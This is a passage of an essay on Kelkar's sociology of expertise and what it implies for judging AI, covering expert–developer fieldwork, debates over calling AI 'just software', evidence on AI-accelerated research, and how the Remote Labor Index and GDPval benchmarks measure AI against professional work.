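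These conditions fit the other cases fairly well. Teaching algebra is an algebra teacher's job and takes up most of her day, while filling in forms for somebody else's dataset is a marginal part of a farmer's. But comparing two projects can't show which of the three conditions mattered most, or whether all three are necessary.

Narayanan and colleagues judge success by whether the developers got the knowledge they needed, but experts may have good reason to withhold it. The researchers acknowledge that some do so because they fear that the company will replace them once it has their knowledge in code. A project on which everyone cooperates could produce a better tool and still lead to fewer experts a few years later. To find out, someone would have to go back and see who still has the work.

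### What language models may change

Researchers did most of this fieldwork before large language models, the programs behind chatbots, were common at work. MultiCo's developers needed games, data from the company's own employees and the HR team's help in collecting that data, which gave the recruiters many chances to influence the result. A language model is already trained, so a company could quickly start using one to rank applications without consulting its recruiters, and the mutual learning that van den Broek and colleagues observed might never begin.

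But recruiters can now write the instructions themselves. A school that wanted its algebra topics in a different order had to request a customized version of the software, whereas a teacher can tell a chatbot in a sentence what to cover and which mistakes to look for. That would give domain experts more control than the Pittsburgh teachers had, if their employers let them use it. Designers of tutoring systems can also combine the two technologies, using a language model to hold the kind of conversation SCHOLAR's makers wanted and knowledge tracing to keep track of the student.

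New fieldwork is needed to determine which tendency is stronger. Kasper Elmholdt, who edited *Expertise In and Around Organizations* (2026) with Huising and Mäkinen, is studying how machine learning affects expertise in public administration. The most useful studies would follow one occupation for several years after a language model is introduced, and record how often its members overrule the software and what happens to them when they do.

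## What does his work imply for judging what AI can do?

Fieldwork of that kind takes years, and schools and employers have to judge AI systems in the meantime. Kelkar has written about the words people use for AI, though he doesn't test AI models. His account of expertise suggests what to ask when someone reports that a model can do a professional's job.

### The trouble with "just software"

Kelkar's essay *How (Not) to Talk about AI*, which CASTAC published in 2017, responds to an *Atlantic* article by Ian Bogost. Bogost complained that companies were calling too many ordinary programs AI. His examples included a device that clips to a tennis net and signals when a ball is out, and Coca-Cola's bots for writing advertisements. Most such systems, he wrote, are "just software", and calling them AI pleases investors and lulls the public into believing in magic. A colleague of his suggested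 a stricter test, under which a program should learn as its environment changes, and what it learns should take people some effort to learn. By that standard, a program that plays Go counts as AI, but one that spots a cat in a picture probably doesn't.

Kelkar finds the article convincing and reads it as a simplified version of a view common in STS. In this view, AI is an arrangement of programs, interfaces and human labor. The programs do narrow tasks that need a lot of computation, while people give them input, supervise them and fill the gaps. The programs seem autonomous because the public doesn't see these people. STS scholars expect the whole arrangement, more than any single technical advance, to change workplaces, and they think it mostly benefits Silicon Valley's capitalists.

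Kelkar still objects to the phrase "just software", partly because it revives an old dispute. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human action can't be reduced to following rules, so AI programs would fail outside the simplified "micro-worlds" in which researchers tested them. AI researchers replied that critics like Dreyfus kept changing the standard for intelligence, so that once a program could play checkers, playing checkers no longer counted. They could say the same of Bogost's article, since recognizing objects in pictures had been very hard thirty years earlier.

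The phrase also suits the companies Bogost was criticizing. Silicon Valley companies like to call their programs tools for people to use for their own purposes. Kelkar counted the word ten times in a manifesto by Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, which mentioned AI only seven times. Unix programmers had used "tool" for a small program that does one thing well, and the counterculture's *Whole Earth Catalog* had offered "tools" to people going back to the land. These associations helped to link computers with freedom. They also make it easy to forget that a company has its own interests in how people use its product. EdX's engineers had a similar effect when they presented themselves as neutral.

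Kelkar ends the essay without choosing between two ways of describing the technology. Talk of "AI" gets people thinking about politics, including the loss of good jobs, but it hides the human labor involved. "Software" and "tool" describe the technology better but sound politically neutral.

The warning about moving the goalposts still holds. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Calling these models "just software" tells us almost nothing about them. The STS description of programs that do narrow tasks while people fill the gaps also looks dated.

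One way out of Kelkar's dilemma is to name the program, the task and the people who do the rest, instead of using either general word. For example, someone who reads "The chatbot marks the homework, and the teacher rechecks any mark a parent disputes" can ask about the teacher's workload without settling whether the chatbot is intelligent.

### Do programs build programs?

In March 2025 Kelkar argued in his newsletter that the category of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning a system that can do almost any intellectual work a person can, makes it harder to think about displaced workers. He held that "programs building programs" is not how technologies succeed, and that the effects of AI depend on products and deployment.

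Programs have since become good at some of the work of building programs. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave AI models eight open-ended research problems, such as choosing data to train a language model. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, and a second AI, the same in every run, wrote the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two to a problem, and the best human attempt at each problem served as the benchmark. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the benchmark, so it typically reached the same result with less than half the computing time. The margin is uncertain because there were only eight problems (the 95 percent interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37). Each run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

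This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The models have mostly become faster at reaching good solutions, while the quality of the final results has kept improving at the old rate.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas in 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a component that was new to the literature. The human submissions had none either, so this result does not support Kelkar. A more serious limit of the test is that the problems came with a clear score. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four of them, the models' efficiency fell by roughly half, though four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. The test also did not cover choosing which problems are worth solving.

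Other evidence on judgment is less favorable to the models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The article also mentions a heavily redacted METR study suggesting that AI may be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic.

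A further clue comes from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any later training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes OpenAI's figures for 13 of its models, all measured on the same sample of the company's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

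AI that speeds up AI research could produce such a curve, but so could something as ordinary as a company catching up after a delay. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of human research and a backlog of computing power almost at once.

Loss is also a poor guide to what a model can do at work. Anthropic's chief science officer notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.

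This evidence makes "programs building programs" a poor reason to dismiss AGI, because AI now does a substantial part of AI research, even if people still choose the problems. But Kelkar's point about products and deployment could be right even if his argument about AGI is wrong.

### From capability to jobs

In October 2025, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of whether AI can complete real freelance projects, such as a product video or a floor plan, at least as well as the professional who first did them. The best AI agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Newer models generally came closer to an acceptable result than older ones, though nearly all of their work failed.

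Progress on such different kinds of work is awkward for Kelkar's view that the category of AGI gets in the way. Mazeika and colleagues give the example of the electronic calculator, which took over the work of human calculators but could not do the jobs they moved to next. A general system might be able to do those jobs too. An illustrator who loses work to AI and considers retraining in video editing needs to know whether the same model is improving at both, which is a question about generality.

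Still, a good benchmark result is not enough for AI to take commissions from freelancers. Someone also has to offer clients a product they trust, at a price they will pay, and take responsibility when a file is wrong. OpenAI's own researchers point out that electricity and computers took years or even decades to spread through the economy, because rules, habits and procedures had to change first.

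Evidence about jobs is harder to interpret than either side suggests. When new figures showed a recovery in entry-level hiring of college graduates, the computer scientist Cal Newport took them as a sign that AI had not been automating those jobs (Newport, in *Who Asked For This?*). The figures are evidence against the more dramatic headlines, but total hiring can rise while AI takes over the work of junior illustrators, and it might have risen further without AI. To measure AI's effect, researchers would need to compare similar occupations or firms that adopted AI at different times.

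Kelkar is right that we can't predict from an AI's capabilities who will lose work or when. But he seems wrong to conclude that thinking about general capability is a hindrance, because it helps us identify which workers should be asking whether they will lose work.

### What a benchmark counts

Kelkar's work also implies a way to read scores like these, although this is an inference and not an argument he makes. A benchmark is a case of commensuration because it measures things as different as a floor plan and a sound effect on the same scale. As with any such scale, it is worth asking who chose the tasks, who graded them and which parts of the job the tasks left out.

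OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared AI with professionals in the same autumn as the Remote Labor Index did, but got a very different number.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 freelance projects in 23 categories | 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations; results from a subset of 220 |
| Source of the tasks | Mostly past work that freelancers sold to the researchers | Professionals, with 14 years' experience on average, drawing on their own work |
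| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| Graders | Trained evaluators who know which work is human | Professionals in the same occupation, who see unlabeled work |
| Left out | Work with clients or teams; most legal work; content writing | Physical work; tasks that need much tacit knowledge or communication |
| Best AI result in 2025 | As good or better on 2.5 percent | As good or better on 47.6 percent |

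Neither figure is a mistake, because the two benchmarks test different work. GDPval's tasks are shorter and include many ordinary office documents. The Remote Labor Index has more video, design and 3D modeling, and it excludes content writing because AI could already do much of it. Excluding that work made AI look worse, so we can't assume that the tasks a benchmark leaves out are ones people do better.

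Both benchmarks leave out the work of finding out what the client wants. In the Remote Labor Index, the freelancer who had completed the project also supplied the brief, and the researchers went back to ask for anything missing. An architect usually starts with much less, perhaps a sketch and clients who disagree about what they want. Patwardhan and colleagues concede that people often have to work out what a task is, and they found that models did worse with less context.

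How the work is graded also matters. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index asked whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the original. They took about 11 minutes on average and agreed with one another 94 percent of the time. Eleven minutes is enough to reject an eight-second video when the client asked for eight minutes, but it may not be enough to find a structural error in a polished set of drawings. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the AI's work improved.

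Even the final percentage involves a choice, because it counts a small job the same as one that cost $10,000. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 both completed 2.1 percent of the projects, but Sonnet's were worth $1,280 in total and Grok's $858. The best agent, Manus, completed 2.5 percent of the projects, but those made up 1.2 percent of the total value.

Professionals had more influence in GDPval than the farmers who collected data for distant developers. They wrote the tasks and graded the answers. But the researchers had already decided to represent each job as a set of separate requests, each ending in a finished file. An accountant might say that much of her work is noticing what a client forgot to mention, and she would have had no way to include that in the test.

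### What the scores get right

A defender of benchmarks can reasonably reply that GDPval's graders know the occupation, spent over an hour on a typical comparison and were not told whose work they were reading. If they judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's about half the time, that result reflects the quality of the work. The blinding was imperfect, since some models had a recognizable style and Grok's responses occasionally included its name, and two graders agreed only 71 percent of the time. But neither problem could plausibly make professionals rate bad work as highly as a colleague's good work.

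A benchmark's omissions also can't easily explain why scores on it rise. Patwardhan and colleagues found that OpenAI's newer models did steadily better on GDPval than its older ones. The benchmark left out conversations with clients for all of them, so the newer models were most likely better at the tasks themselves. Anyone who responds to each new score by saying that the real job lies elsewhere is doing what AI researchers accused Dreyfus of. Critics can avoid this by naming the missing part of the job in advance and then testing it, for instance by letting the AI question a client who has not yet made up her mind.

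Usefulness has risen along with scores, at least in programming, but not at the same rate. AI models from early 2025 slowed down experienced open-source developers, while newer data suggest that more recent models speed developers up considerably (METR (2026)). METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 study of code changes that AI agents had written for a well-known benchmark. All of the changes passed the benchmark's automatic tests, but the software's maintainers, the domain experts who have to keep working with the code afterward, would have rejected about half.
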